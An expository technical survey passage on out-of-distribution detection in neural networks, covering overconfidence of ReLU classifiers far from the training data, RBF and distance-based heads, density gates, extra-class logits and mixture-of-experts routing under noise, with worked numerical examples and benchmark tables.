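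With a ceiling of 2, the probability of "dog" in the example never rises above 0.88. In a wide layer, however, the limit on the probability may be too high to help. Suppose 512 units feed 1,000 classes, the ceiling is 1 and the constants are equal. If one class's weights on 256 units are 0.05 larger than those of every other class, and an input drives exactly those units to the ceiling, the gap is 256 × 0.05 = 12.8 and the probability of that class is 0.997.

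The ceiling also does not ensure that a far input scores below a familiar one. If the ceiling is the 90th percentile of ID activations, only about a tenth of those activations reach it, but as an input moves outward along a ray, every unit that keeps growing eventually does. A far input's energy score can therefore exceed that of most familiar inputs even after clipping. RAS also limits the logits, by replacing each activation with the ID average for its rank, but this gives a far input the same set of activation values as an average familiar one.

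Some standard components impose a similar limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations for each input, so the logits after it stay within bounds. Batch normalisation keeps only the training data within bounds. Sigmoid units also prevent unlimited growth because their output flattens at both ends. In small experiments, Vernekar and colleagues still found many overconfident predictions in sigmoid networks, though the results were less extreme than with ReLU.

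GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, does not limit a network's responses far from the training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce x² on a short interval, and the outputs of 14 grew without bound in both directions. A single GELU unit's output approaches zero in one direction and grows in the other, so units with positive input weights produced the growth on one side and units with negative weights produced it on the other.

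### Units that respond only near stored examples

A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from distances. If dₗ is the distance from the input to stored example l, the logit of class k is

zₖ = Σₗ Aₖₗ exp(−β dₗ²)

where the weights A are learned and β sets how quickly a unit's response fades. When the nearest stored example is at distance r, no exponential exceeds exp(−βr²). Every logit therefore shrinks to zero as r grows, whatever the weights, and the K classes become equally probable.

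Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let S be the largest such total. Every probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/β) log( S / log(1 + Kε) )

With two classes, β = 1 and S = 10, both probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55 at distances beyond 2.16. Multiplying the weights by 100 increases that distance only to 3.04, because the exponential falls quickly. As distance grows, the energy score approaches log K, about 0.69 for two classes, so a threshold above that value rejects all sufficiently distant inputs.

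The guarantee holds in the space where the network measures distance. If an ordinary network first converts images into features, an image unlike the training data may have features close to those of a stored example, and the RBF layer then responds strongly. Hein and colleagues describe extending the result to a class of neural networks as a very important open problem. Networks with several layers of distance-based units are one experimental approach to it.

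### A density model that controls the output

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, kept the ReLU classifier and placed a gate on its output. They fitted two density models, one to the training images and one to a large collection of other images. Each is a mixture of 100 bell-shaped (Gaussian) components. Comparing the two densities gives q, the estimated probability that an input is in-distribution. With M classes, the final probability of a class is

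p = q × (softmax probability) + (1 − q) / M

When q is 1, the classifier's answer passes unchanged. When q is 0, every class receives 1/M.

Suppose there are ten classes, the softmax probability is 0.99, and ID inputs and outliers are equally common. If the ID density is 100 times the outlier density, q is 0.99 and the final probability is 0.98. The final probability falls to 0.545 when the densities are equal, and to 0.109 when the outlier density is 100 times the ID density.

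The proof requires every outlier component to be wider than every ID component. The ID density then falls faster with distance, so q tends to zero and all the probabilities tend to 1/M. Meinke and Hein give an explicit distance beyond which no class exceeds (1 + ε)/M. The gate multiplies every softmax probability by the same q and adds the same amount to each, so the order of the classes never changes. For a changed image of a known class, the gate therefore lowers the classifier's confidence but keeps its label.

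Meinke and Hein used the same formulas to certify a maximum confidence for every point in a ball around an input, by bounding the ID density from above and the outlier density from below over the ball. They then searched balls around noise images, where their own model's confidence could not exceed 1.1/M, for images that other detectors would accept. Each of the other methods failed on at least one dataset. The certificates in this test surround noise, which should be easy to reject, so they offer no comparable assurance about photographs of objects the model was not trained on.

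### An extra class that wins far away

Another approach adds a class for "none of these" and trains it on outlier images. Vernekar and colleagues tested this on points in a plane, with two known classes centred 20 units apart and training outliers close around them. A network trained to give the two classes equal probability on those outliers still became highly confident about many points further out, while a network with the extra class assigned distant points to that class. They could not prove that training always produces this result, because an ordinary logit for the extra class may rise more slowly than another class's.

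Rashid and colleagues designed the extra logit so that it must eventually win. If **g** is the list of penultimate features, each ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features, while the extra logit is a weighted sum of their squares with positive weights only:

z_extra = Σₘ wₘ gₘ² + b

Squares grow faster than the features, so the extra class overtakes the others once the features are large enough. Rashid and colleagues proved that no original class can approach a probability of 1 far from the training data, whatever network produces the features. For ReLU features, they also proved that the extra class becomes the most probable one along almost every ray.

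In the cat and dog example, let h be the dog unit's activation and let the extra logit be 0.1h² − 3 on that side. At the edge of the training data, h is 2 and the extra class has a probability of about 0.01. At x = 11, h is 10, the extra logit is 7 and the dog logit is 10, so the classifier still gives "dog" a probability of 0.95. The extra class becomes more probable than "dog" only beyond x = 13.4. At x = 21, the extra logit is 37 and the dog logit is 20, so the extra class has a probability of almost 1. The theorem guarantees that such a crossing point exists, but not that it is close to the training data.

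This construction lets the features keep growing instead of inhibiting them. It uses their growth as evidence that an input is unfamiliar, much as a large response can signal novelty in cortex.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports behaviour that seems to contradict the theorem. In tests of convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with three training losses, predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data. This constant was usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that is the share of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes would each receive a probability of about 0.1.

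Most of the test inputs were altered versions of known classes, such as noisy photographs and sketches. As outputs drifted towards the constant, confidence therefore fell on images that still had a correct label.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to shrinking features. Training inputs produce activations along the few directions to which the next layer's weights respond strongly. Unfamiliar inputs produce more activation in other directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal. Little of it remains in the later layers, where the constants added at each layer determine most of the output. The weights thus act as a filter, although they were not designed to. Kang and colleagues also proved that the output can collapse in this way in simplified ReLU networks, assuming inputs of length at most 1.

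That assumption helps to reconcile the two results, since the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size. Suppose a two-class network computes a logit gap of 2u + 0.1v. The training inputs vary mainly in u, so the learned weight on v is small. A typical input (1, 0) has a gap of 2 and a top probability of 0.88. The unfamiliar input (0, 1) has the same size but a different direction, which reduces the gap to 0.1 and the probability to 0.52, close to the constant 0.5. Increasing the size of this input 100 times, to (0, 100), raises the gap to 10 and the probability to 0.99995.

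The tests by Hein and colleagues show signs of both effects. Their MNIST network's top probability averaged 46% on smoothed noise images within the valid range, compared with 99% on digits. But scaling random noise by a median factor of 1.5 was enough to raise the top probability to 99.9%.

Rocha and colleagues also conclude that each result holds in its own setting, but part of their explanation is weaker. They argue that a softmax output cannot diverge because its probabilities sum to one, but one probability can still approach 1, as the theorem describes. They also cite normalisation layers, although Kang and colleagues observed similar shrinkage in networks without them.

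The drift towards the constant has known exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial digits produced larger features than ordinary digits and predictions further from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimated age from photographs of faces moved towards the constant when the researchers blurred the images and away from it when they added speckled noise. They suggest the network may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

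Designers can use this drift towards a constant prediction by choosing a loss for which the constant leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same label earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, which is less than the 0 for abstaining, so the constant prediction leads to abstaining. The network abstained more often as the inputs became less like the training data, while an ordinary classifier continued to choose labels.

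### What no detector can learn from familiar data alone

Guarantees about inputs far from the training data do not ensure that a network can detect every kind of outlier. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derived a necessary condition for learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs and proved that such detection cannot be learned in several settings. They add that some of the conditions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

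In this theory, a learner sees only in-distribution (ID) samples, and its detector must work for every pair of ID and outlier distributions that the problem allows. If the two overlap, the same input can come from either, so perfect detection is impossible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that removing the overlap is not enough, even if the learner can use as many samples as each case requires.

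Suppose there are a million breeds of dog, half of them familiar and half outliers, and the learner doesn't know which are which. A training set of 1,000 photographs shows it at most 1,000 familiar breeds. If a detector accepts every unseen breed, it accepts all the outliers, and if it rejects every unseen breed, it rejects at least 99.8% of the familiar ones. More photographs would eventually solve this problem because the number of breeds is finite, but with infinitely many possible inputs, there may be no sufficient number of examples.

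OOD detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates familiar inputs from outliers. The learner can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as the number of examples grows. Like an RBF unit, it responds to an input based on its distance from a stored point. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that one sample size suffices for all cases if the region of familiar inputs has a limited diameter. Near-OOD inputs are difficult because there may be no minimum distance between them and familiar inputs.

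### Why far guarantees say little about near-OOD inputs

A limit as distance goes to infinity doesn't constrain the response to any particular input at a moderate distance. Training a network to be less confident on far inputs can also leave its responses to near ones unaffected. Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, including noise altered to raise their confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average top probability on noise fell from 83% to 10%. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers rose from 85.0% to 98.1%, but for CIFAR-100, whose images are much more like the training data, it went from 85.6% to 85.2%. The theorem still applied to the retrained network, which reached 99.9% confidence on noise scaled by a median factor of 45.3.

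Rashid and colleagues measured the performance of the same networks on both far and ordinary inputs. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The far inputs are random noise multiplied by 10,000. The ordinary inputs come from four other image collections and two kinds of noise within the valid range.

| Method | Trained on outlier images | Far inputs | Ordinary inputs |
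|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | No | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the features | No | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| Equal probabilities on outliers | Yes | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary extra class | Yes | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| Extra class with squared features | Yes | 0.0 | 25.9 |

The Gaussian mixture rejected every far input but accepted two-thirds of the ordinary ones. Squaring the features made the extra class reliable on far inputs, and its result on ordinary inputs was within the error bars of the version without squaring. Both extra-class networks were trained on 300,000 outlier images that the mixture did not use, so their advantage over it on ordinary inputs may come largely from those images.

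## Experiments with networks built to fall silent on unfamiliar inputs

A layer of distance-based units outputs almost nothing when an input is far from every stored example, and researchers have built classifiers on this property since the 1990s. In *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025) stacked several such layers and added a variable that carries this near-zero response from one layer to the next. On features from large pretrained networks, their design detects out-of-distribution images better than softmax confidence does, but simpler distance scores on the same features often do better.

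### Radial basis function networks and DUQ

In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each unit outputs exp(−βd²), where d is the input's distance from a stored point called its centroid. A larger β makes the unit narrower. Traditionally, training began with a clustering algorithm that grouped the training examples and placed a centroid in each group. The distances within the groups then set the units' widths, and a regression fitted the weights that turn the units' outputs into class scores. Khanna and colleagues explain that this shallow design limited how well the networks could handle complex problems.

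Some early convolutional networks used RBF units as their output layer. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, say researchers quickly abandoned them because the centroids were unstable and the gradients, the signals that guide training, often vanished. Their own method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), revived the idea. An ordinary network turns the image into features f(x), and each class c has a learned matrix W_c and a centroid **e**_c with n coordinates. The confidence in class c is

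K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − **e**_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where σ sets the width. With σ = 0.1, an average squared difference of 0.01 per coordinate gives a confidence of 0.61, and a difference of 0.1 gives 0.007. The confidences need not sum to one, so all of them can be close to zero.

DUQ treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question during training and sets each centroid to a running average of that class's features. These changes made training stable enough for DUQ to match the accuracy of a softmax model on CIFAR-10 (94.2% against 94.1%).

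### Feature collapse

A distance-based head can only detect differences that the features preserve. Suppose a classifier separates cars from dogs by a single feature, the amount of fur, with cars at 0 and dogs at 1. A dinner plate also has no fur, so its feature value matches the car centroid and the head classifies it as a car with a confidence of 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use the term "feature collapse" for cases where a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones.

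A network trained only on labels can still respond to unfamiliar inputs as if they were familiar. In an example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, training inputs have two ordinary-sized coordinates, but the label depends only on the sign of the first. The network can therefore ignore the second coordinate and treat (1, 1000) as a normal input. That would be a mistake if the second coordinate were a medical reading, but probably not if it were the temperature on a distant planet.

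DUQ counters collapse with a penalty on the gradient of the summed confidences with respect to the image. The penalty is smallest when the squared length of this gradient is 1, so it discourages the sum from changing too sharply or too little as the image changes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN house numbers as the OOD set, AUROC was 92.7% with the penalty and 86.1% without it. A plain softmax network reached 90.6%, so the distance-based head did better than softmax only when the penalty had changed the features it received. The penalty also reduced accuracy to 93.2%.

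The penalty mattered much less when FashionMNIST clothing images were the familiar data and MNIST digits were the OOD set. DUQ scored 94.8% without the penalty, 95.5% with a weak one and 93.4% with a strong one, compared with 84.3% for softmax. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that collapse is worse on CIFAR-10 because its classes are more varied. They call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative, since a network could satisfy the penalty and still be insensitive to many kinds of change in its input.

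*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a ResNet-50 did not converge to a reasonable model on the larger datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. Replacing the penalty with a limit on how far each layer can stretch its input made training possible, but other methods were more stable and performed better. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, cautions that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on architecture and training choices.

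### Units that output exactly zero

An exponential response approaches zero but never reaches it. In *The Compact Support Neural Network*, Barbu and Mou (2021) replaced the exponential with max(0, R − d²), where d is the distance between the input and the unit's center. This response is exactly zero once d² exceeds R. Their final layer has no bias terms, so every logit is zero when all the units are silent.

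Silent units also provide no gradient, which makes such a network hard to train directly. Barbu and Mou therefore start with an ordinary ReLU network and gradually bend its units into closed regions, using a shape parameter α. For input **x** and weights **w**, a unit outputs

max(0, α(R − ‖**x**‖² − ‖**w**‖²) + 2**w**·**x**)

This unit is a ReLU at α = 0 and the distance-based unit above at α = 1. With a single input x, w = 2 and R = 1, the unit responds to every positive x at α = 0, to values between 0.70 and 4.30 at α = 0.8, and only to values between 1 and 3 at α = 1. Barbu and Mou stop increasing α before the classification error becomes unacceptable.

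They report better OOD detection than competing methods, including DUQ, on two of three datasets. The units received features from a convolutional network, so they were guaranteed to stay silent only when an input's features were far from those of the training data. A dinner plate could still activate them if the network gave it the same features as a car.

### Why stacked RBF layers fail

Khanna and colleagues wanted a network with several distance-based layers. Each layer computes how closely its input matches its centroids and passes weighted sums of these matches to the next layer. The last layer has one centroid per class. As in DUQ, the network decides separately whether the input belongs to each class, so its outputs for an unfamiliar input should ideally all be near zero.

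Training with backpropagation produced accurate classifiers that had lost the ability to fall silent on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse. The first layer learns centroids near the cats and dogs but none near the horses, so it outputs all zeros for a horse. A later layer places a centroid at zero and connects it to "horse". Every horse then gets the correct label, but the first layer also outputs all zeros for a truck, which matches no cat or dog centroid, so the network labels it a horse with high confidence.

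Khanna and colleagues call the left-out class a 0-mapped class. When a network maps a class to zero, a zero output from a hidden layer no longer means that the input is unknown. They saw this problem in a two-dimensional test with four crescent-shaped classes, where the network assigned one class high confidence for inputs far from all the data.

### The depression mechanism

Their remedy is a number called the depression, which travels through the network alongside the signal. Despite its name, a high value leaves the signal intact. It starts at 1, and each layer updates it as follows:

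gate = min(1, recovery × previous depression)

new depression = (best match in this layer) × gate

The layer also multiplies all its matches by the gate before passing them on. Recovery is a constant slightly above 1. With the suggested value of 1.05, a familiar input and an unfamiliar one might develop like this:

| Input | Best matches in layers 1, 2 and 3 | Depression after layers 1, 2 and 3 |
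|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

If a fourth layer gives the answer, its gate is 0.84 for the familiar input and 0.09 for the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar input then cannot receive a confidence above 0.09, even if it lands exactly on a class centroid. The same limit applies to a horse with no nearby centroid in the first layer, so placing a centroid there now reduces the training loss.

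Recovery prevents small mismatches from accumulating. An input whose best match is above 0.952 in every layer keeps its gate fully open, and the familiar input ends at 0.80 instead of the 0.73 it would reach without recovery. The effect of a serious mismatch lasts much longer: if depression falls to 0.1, the gate needs about 48 layers of perfect matches to open fully again. Khanna and colleagues' code uses a default recovery of 1.1, which shortens this to about 25 layers.

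### Very wide units and the width penalty

The first version of the mechanism did not work because training produced at least one unit in each layer so wide that almost any input matched it. With β = 0.0001, for example, an input at distance 10 still has a match of 0.99. The gate depends on the best match, so one such unit keeps it open for almost any input.

Khanna and colleagues therefore made wide units weaker, following the Gaussian bell curve, whose peak gets lower as it widens. Multiplying each match by β made training unstable, so they multiplied by the ratio of β to its starting value instead. The ratio starts at 1, so the network can learn its centroids first. If β falls from 1 to 0.0001, the unit's match can no longer exceed 0.0001.

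The formula also makes narrow units stronger. In a hidden layer, a unit whose β has doubled can produce a match of up to 2, which raises the depression faster than the recovery constant does. Several such units in successive layers could partly reopen a gate that should stay closed. Khanna and colleagues do not report checking whether this happens in trained networks.

### The MNIST test and its limits

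After the test with crescent-shaped classes, Khanna and colleagues trained the complete design directly on MNIST pixels. The network had four layers, with 200 centroids in each of the first three and ten in the last. It classified more than 97.5% of test digits correctly. AUROC was 95% against both FashionMNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Many OOD images had confidences near zero, but FPR95 was 32% for FashionMNIST and 35% for KMNIST. They describe the results as competitive with the best existing methods but not better.

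They name two obstacles to using larger image datasets. The layers have no convolutions, the small filters that ordinary image networks apply across a picture. Gradients also vanish with depth, because each layer multiplies the signal by another number, usually below 1. If the best match were 0.5 in each of 20 layers, the depression would end at about 0.000002. A gate that blocks the forward signal this strongly also blocks most of the error signal the early layers need to learn.

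### Results on pretrained features

To avoid both obstacles, Khanna and colleagues trained four or five RBF layers as a head on frozen features from other networks, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabelled images. They compared the head with seven scores computed from the same features. The tables give AUROC in per cent, as near-OOD / far-OOD, on the OpenOOD v1.5 datasets.

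**DINOv2 features**

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF head | 96.0 / 97.6 | 89.2 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 96.8 | 78.8 / 92.6 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.7 / 90.3 | 83.9 / 87.3 | 79.1 / 86.3 | 67.8 / 73.0 |
| ODIN | 96.3 / 97.2 | 85.7 / 89.1 | 81.5 / 84.5 | 55.6 / 49.2 |
| GEN (entropy of the softmax output) | 97.0 / 97.9 | 88.4 / 91.7 | 88.0 / 94.1 | 70.2 / 75.2 |
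| SHE, inner product with stored patterns | 95.2 / 97.5 | 94.1 / 95.5 | 91.8 / 98.3 | 81.8 / 94.8 |
| SHE, distance to stored patterns | 97.6 / 98.7 | 94.9 / 96.4 | 92.6 / 97.8 | 83.6 / 94.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.6 / 96.1 | 91.4 / 86.6 | 81.5 / 96.2 | 77.5 / 94.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 98.3 / 99.2 | 95.2 / 97.5 | 94.8 / 98.9 | 83.8 / 96.3 |

**CLIP features**

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
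|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF head | 95.8 / 98.5 | 86.5 / 96.0 | 85.1 / 94.8 | 72.0 / 88.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.7 / 76.6 | 72.9 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.5 | 65.0 / 69.8 |
| ODIN | 83.6 / 74.3 | 64.7 / 53.0 | 69.2 / 73.4 | 61.5 / 63.2 |
| GEN | 89.2 / 87.0 | 74.5 / 71.6 | 80.7 / 88.1 | 68.5 / 75.3 |
| SHE, inner product | 93.5 / 99.0 | 88.7 / 97.4 | 80.2 / 89.8 | 66.8 / 79.6 |
| SHE, distance | 94.7 / 99.1 | 89.7 / 98.0 | 85.6 / 93.4 | 74.0 / 85.4 |
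| Nearest neighbours | 90.7 / 97.8 | 82.1 / 91.4 | 68.4 / 72.3 | 57.8 / 61.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.7 / 97.8 | 93.2 / 98.8 | 92.1 / 97.9 | 78.2 / 91.5 |

The RBF head outperforms the maximum softmax probability in all 16 comparisons. But on DINOv2 features, the relative Mahalanobis distance and the distance version of SHE both outperform the RBF head in all eight comparisons. On CLIP features, the Mahalanobis score outperforms it in six of eight, with a near tie on CIFAR-10. These three methods measure distance in the features directly, without stacked layers or a gate. The RBF head is also less accurate on CIFAR-100, where it classifies 85.3% of images correctly with DINOv2, compared with 87.6% for the standard classifier that the other methods use.

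Softmax looks much worse by FPR95 than by AUROC, which is the more informative measure here. Khanna and colleagues report an FPR95 of 100% for softmax in 14 of 16 cases, including some with AUROCs near 90%. Rounding is one possible explanation. If more than 5% of OOD images have a probability that rounds to exactly 1, a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images must reject every image.

A separate test on CLIP features and CIFAR-10 varied the number of layers in the head from one to four. Detection improved slightly with depth for the RBF head and worsened for ordinary ReLU heads scored by softmax confidence. This is better evidence that the layers themselves affect detection, because every head used the same features.

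Changing the features had a larger effect on CIFAR-100. The same kind of head reached 77.3% on near-OOD and 80.5% on far-OOD images with features from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, compared with 89.2% and 93.2% with features from DINOv2. Khanna and colleagues hypothesize that general-purpose models are less prone to feature collapse because they learn from more data and without a classification loss.

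### Related designs from 2025 and 2026

No independent replication of the depression mechanism seems to have appeared, but other groups have built similar forms of silence into networks. Moriai, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks*, worked with a network that stores patterns and updates its state until it settles on one of them. Normally, even an unfamiliar input ends up at a familiar pattern. Their version sets the state to zero whenever

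Σᵢ exp(βmᵢ) < γ

where mᵢ is the inner product of the state with stored pattern i, β scales the matches and γ is a constant. The logarithm of the left side has the same form as the energy score, so this is an energy threshold inside the network. With two patterns, β = 1 and γ = 5, matches of (3, 0) sum to 21.1 and pass, while (0.5, 0.5) sum to 3.3 and lead to zero. Because the matches are inner products, an input ten times as large as the second one has matches of (5, 5) and passes easily. The gate stops weak matches, which is different from stopping distant inputs.

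With CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, Moriai and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 5.9% over nine OOD sets, compared with 7.4% for SHE and 15.3% for the energy score. With CIFAR-100 and another network, their score and SHE were within error bars of each other (35.3% against 35.6%). They ran this benchmark without the repeated updates, so it tested the score but not whether the network's response falls to zero on unfamiliar inputs. In a smaller test with the updates, an earlier Hopfield score could barely separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs after four steps, while their score still separated them.

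Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), whose connections are adjustable curves. Training changes only the parts of each curve that the training data reach. The detector compares the trained network with an untrained copy and flags an input if their responses barely differ. Each curve sees one feature at a time, so after training on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the detector can miss the new combination (1, 1). Canevaro and colleagues reduce this problem by training separate detectors for different parts of the data. They report the highest overall average AUROC on all seven benchmarks, four with images and three with medical records.

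In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested different widths for the RBF units in a KAN-based head on frozen features, with new classes added in stages. On photographs of 200 bird species added in five stages, halving the width reduced FPR95 from 59.7% to 57.9% and accuracy from 81.6% to 80.8%. Halving it again left FPR95 unchanged and reduced accuracy to 77.3%. Learned widths did slightly worse than fixed ones on average, which Udayangani and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the familiar classes. Khanna and colleagues' units had instead become too wide, but in both cases the training loss did not directly depend on how well the widths suited unfamiliar inputs.

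Udayangani and colleagues got better results with narrower units for older classes and wider ones for recent classes. The improvement was smaller on ImageNet-R, where one class can include sketches, cartoons and origami. They explain that narrow units are less tolerant of such variation within a class.

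## Experiments with mixture-of-experts routing

A standard mixture-of-experts (MoE) router always selects the same number of sub-networks, called experts, so some experts respond even to an unfamiliar input, while a layer of distance-based units can stay inactive. In several experiments, MoE models stayed more accurate than ordinary networks on noisy inputs. A router's internal uncertainty can also help detect unfamiliar questions, though only moderately well.

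The design is common in large language models. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard used it when the paper was written.

### How top-k routing works

In a language model, the router handles one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If **x** is the list of numbers representing the token, the router computes one logit per expert, **h** = W**x**, where W is a table of learned weights. Softmax turns the logits into weights, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs of the k experts with the largest ones:

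gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

**y** = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(**x**), summed over the k chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(**x**) is the output of expert i. Published formulas differ in which experts the denominator includes. *RouterInterp* (2026) and Li and Wicker's paper sum over all the experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) and *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) sum over only the chosen experts, so the chosen experts' weights always add up to one.

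Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token.

| Token | Logits | Chosen weights, softmax over all four | Their total | Chosen weights, normalised over the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (3, 1, 0, −1) | 0.83, 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Unfamiliar | (0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1) | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.52, 0.48 |

The router scores no expert much higher than the others for the unfamiliar token. When the weights are normalised over the two chosen experts, they still sum to 1, so the response is not reduced. When the softmax covers all four experts, the chosen pair's weights sum to 0.55, which inhibits the response somewhat. This sum cannot fall below k divided by the number of experts, where k is the number chosen per token. That minimum is 0.5 here and about 0.07 in a model that uses 4 of 60 experts.

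Even that partial inhibition depends on the size of the token's representation. If the unfamiliar token's representation were ten times as large, its logits would be (2, 1, 0, −1) and the total weight would rise to 0.88. The router's confidence increases far from the data for the same reason that a ReLU classifier's does, unless a normalisation layer before the router fixes the representation's size.

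Designers also train routers to spread tokens across all experts, because routers otherwise tend to send most tokens to a few. Teng and colleagues describe the usual remedy, an extra loss proportional to n Σ fᵢPᵢ, where n is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ its average weight. With four experts and one chosen per token, n Σ fᵢPᵢ equals 1 when tokens are spread evenly and 4 when a single expert receives every token and all the weight. Some models add shared experts that process every token regardless of the router.

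### Correct routing filters noise

Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, derived conditions under which choosing one expert reduces the effect of noise. In their model, the features divide into blocks, one per expert. A clean input has non-zero features in only one block, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of those features. They then add Gaussian noise to every feature. A dense predictor uses all the features, so it picks up noise from blocks that contain no signal, which the correct expert avoids by using only its own block.

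The main result assumes linear experts, the same total number of parameters in both models, the best possible weights for unlimited data, and a router that always picks the correct expert. Sun and colleagues prove that a simple router can come close to this ideal with enough examples, provided the features form separate blocks.

Suppose there are two equally common blocks with one feature each. Each feature has a variance of 1, the correct weight is 1, and the training noise has a variance of 0.2. The best weight is 0.83 for an expert and 0.71 for the dense predictor. Their average squared errors are as follows.

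| Test condition | Correct expert | Dense predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise as in training | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Noise with a variance of 1 | 0.72 | 1.10 |

Always answering zero would give an error of 1, so at the higher noise level only the expert is still useful.

Sun and colleagues say that experts do better under increased noise if, for example, the signal's variance is more than four times that of the training noise. Their formulas do not support this when there are many experts. With 64 equally common blocks and the same variances as above, the dense predictor has the smaller error once the variance of the test noise exceeds about 2.3, because training shrank its weights to about 0.07. Above that level, both predictors do worse than always answering zero.

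The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Sun and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations of T5-small, a language model, and added strong noise to those activations. On three of four text datasets, performance fell by 7.7% to 8.6% for the MoE classifier and by 9.3% to 12.4% for three regularised linear classifiers. On the fourth, AG News, the MoE classifier had the largest drop, 7.8% compared with 3.9% to 6.0% for the linear classifiers.

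Sun and colleagues also compared two vision transformers on ImageNet photographs with and without added Gaussian noise. On clean images, accuracy was 84.8% for the MoE model and 84.3% for the dense one. At the highest noise level, it was 59.7% for the MoE model and 46.6% for the dense one. They attribute this difference to sparse routing, but the models also differed in input image width (384 pixels for the MoE model and 224 for the dense one), base size and training recipe, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the router.

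### Misrouting and under-trained experts

The advantage can disappear if noise sends an input to the wrong expert. In the two-block example, if a disturbance adds a signal twice as strong as usual to the wrong block and the router selects that block's expert, the average error is 3.92 for the expert and 2.33 for the dense predictor, which still uses the correct feature. Sun and colleagues say their general formulas for misrouting are hard to compare, and suggest that a dense model might do better in special cases, such as when only two experts are ever in use.

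An OOD input, as most benchmarks define it, belongs to none of the blocks. It therefore has no correct expert, and the favourable result does not apply to it.

Routers in trained language models change their choice of experts under noise. Li and Wicker tested Granite-MoE, an IBM model that picks 8 of 40 experts per token, by comparing its choices before and after adding noise. They measured similarity as the number of experts chosen both times divided by the number chosen at least once. In the ten layers most sensitive to noise, similarity averaged 0.95 at the lowest noise level and 0.42 at the highest. Two sets of eight that share five experts have a similarity of 5/11, or 0.45, so roughly three of the eight experts changed at the highest level.

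At the highest level, the noise across all 1,536 of a token's coordinates was about 39% as long as the token itself, though Li and Wicker present such disturbances as very small. Their scale is easy to misread because the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation equal to only 1% of the average token's length.

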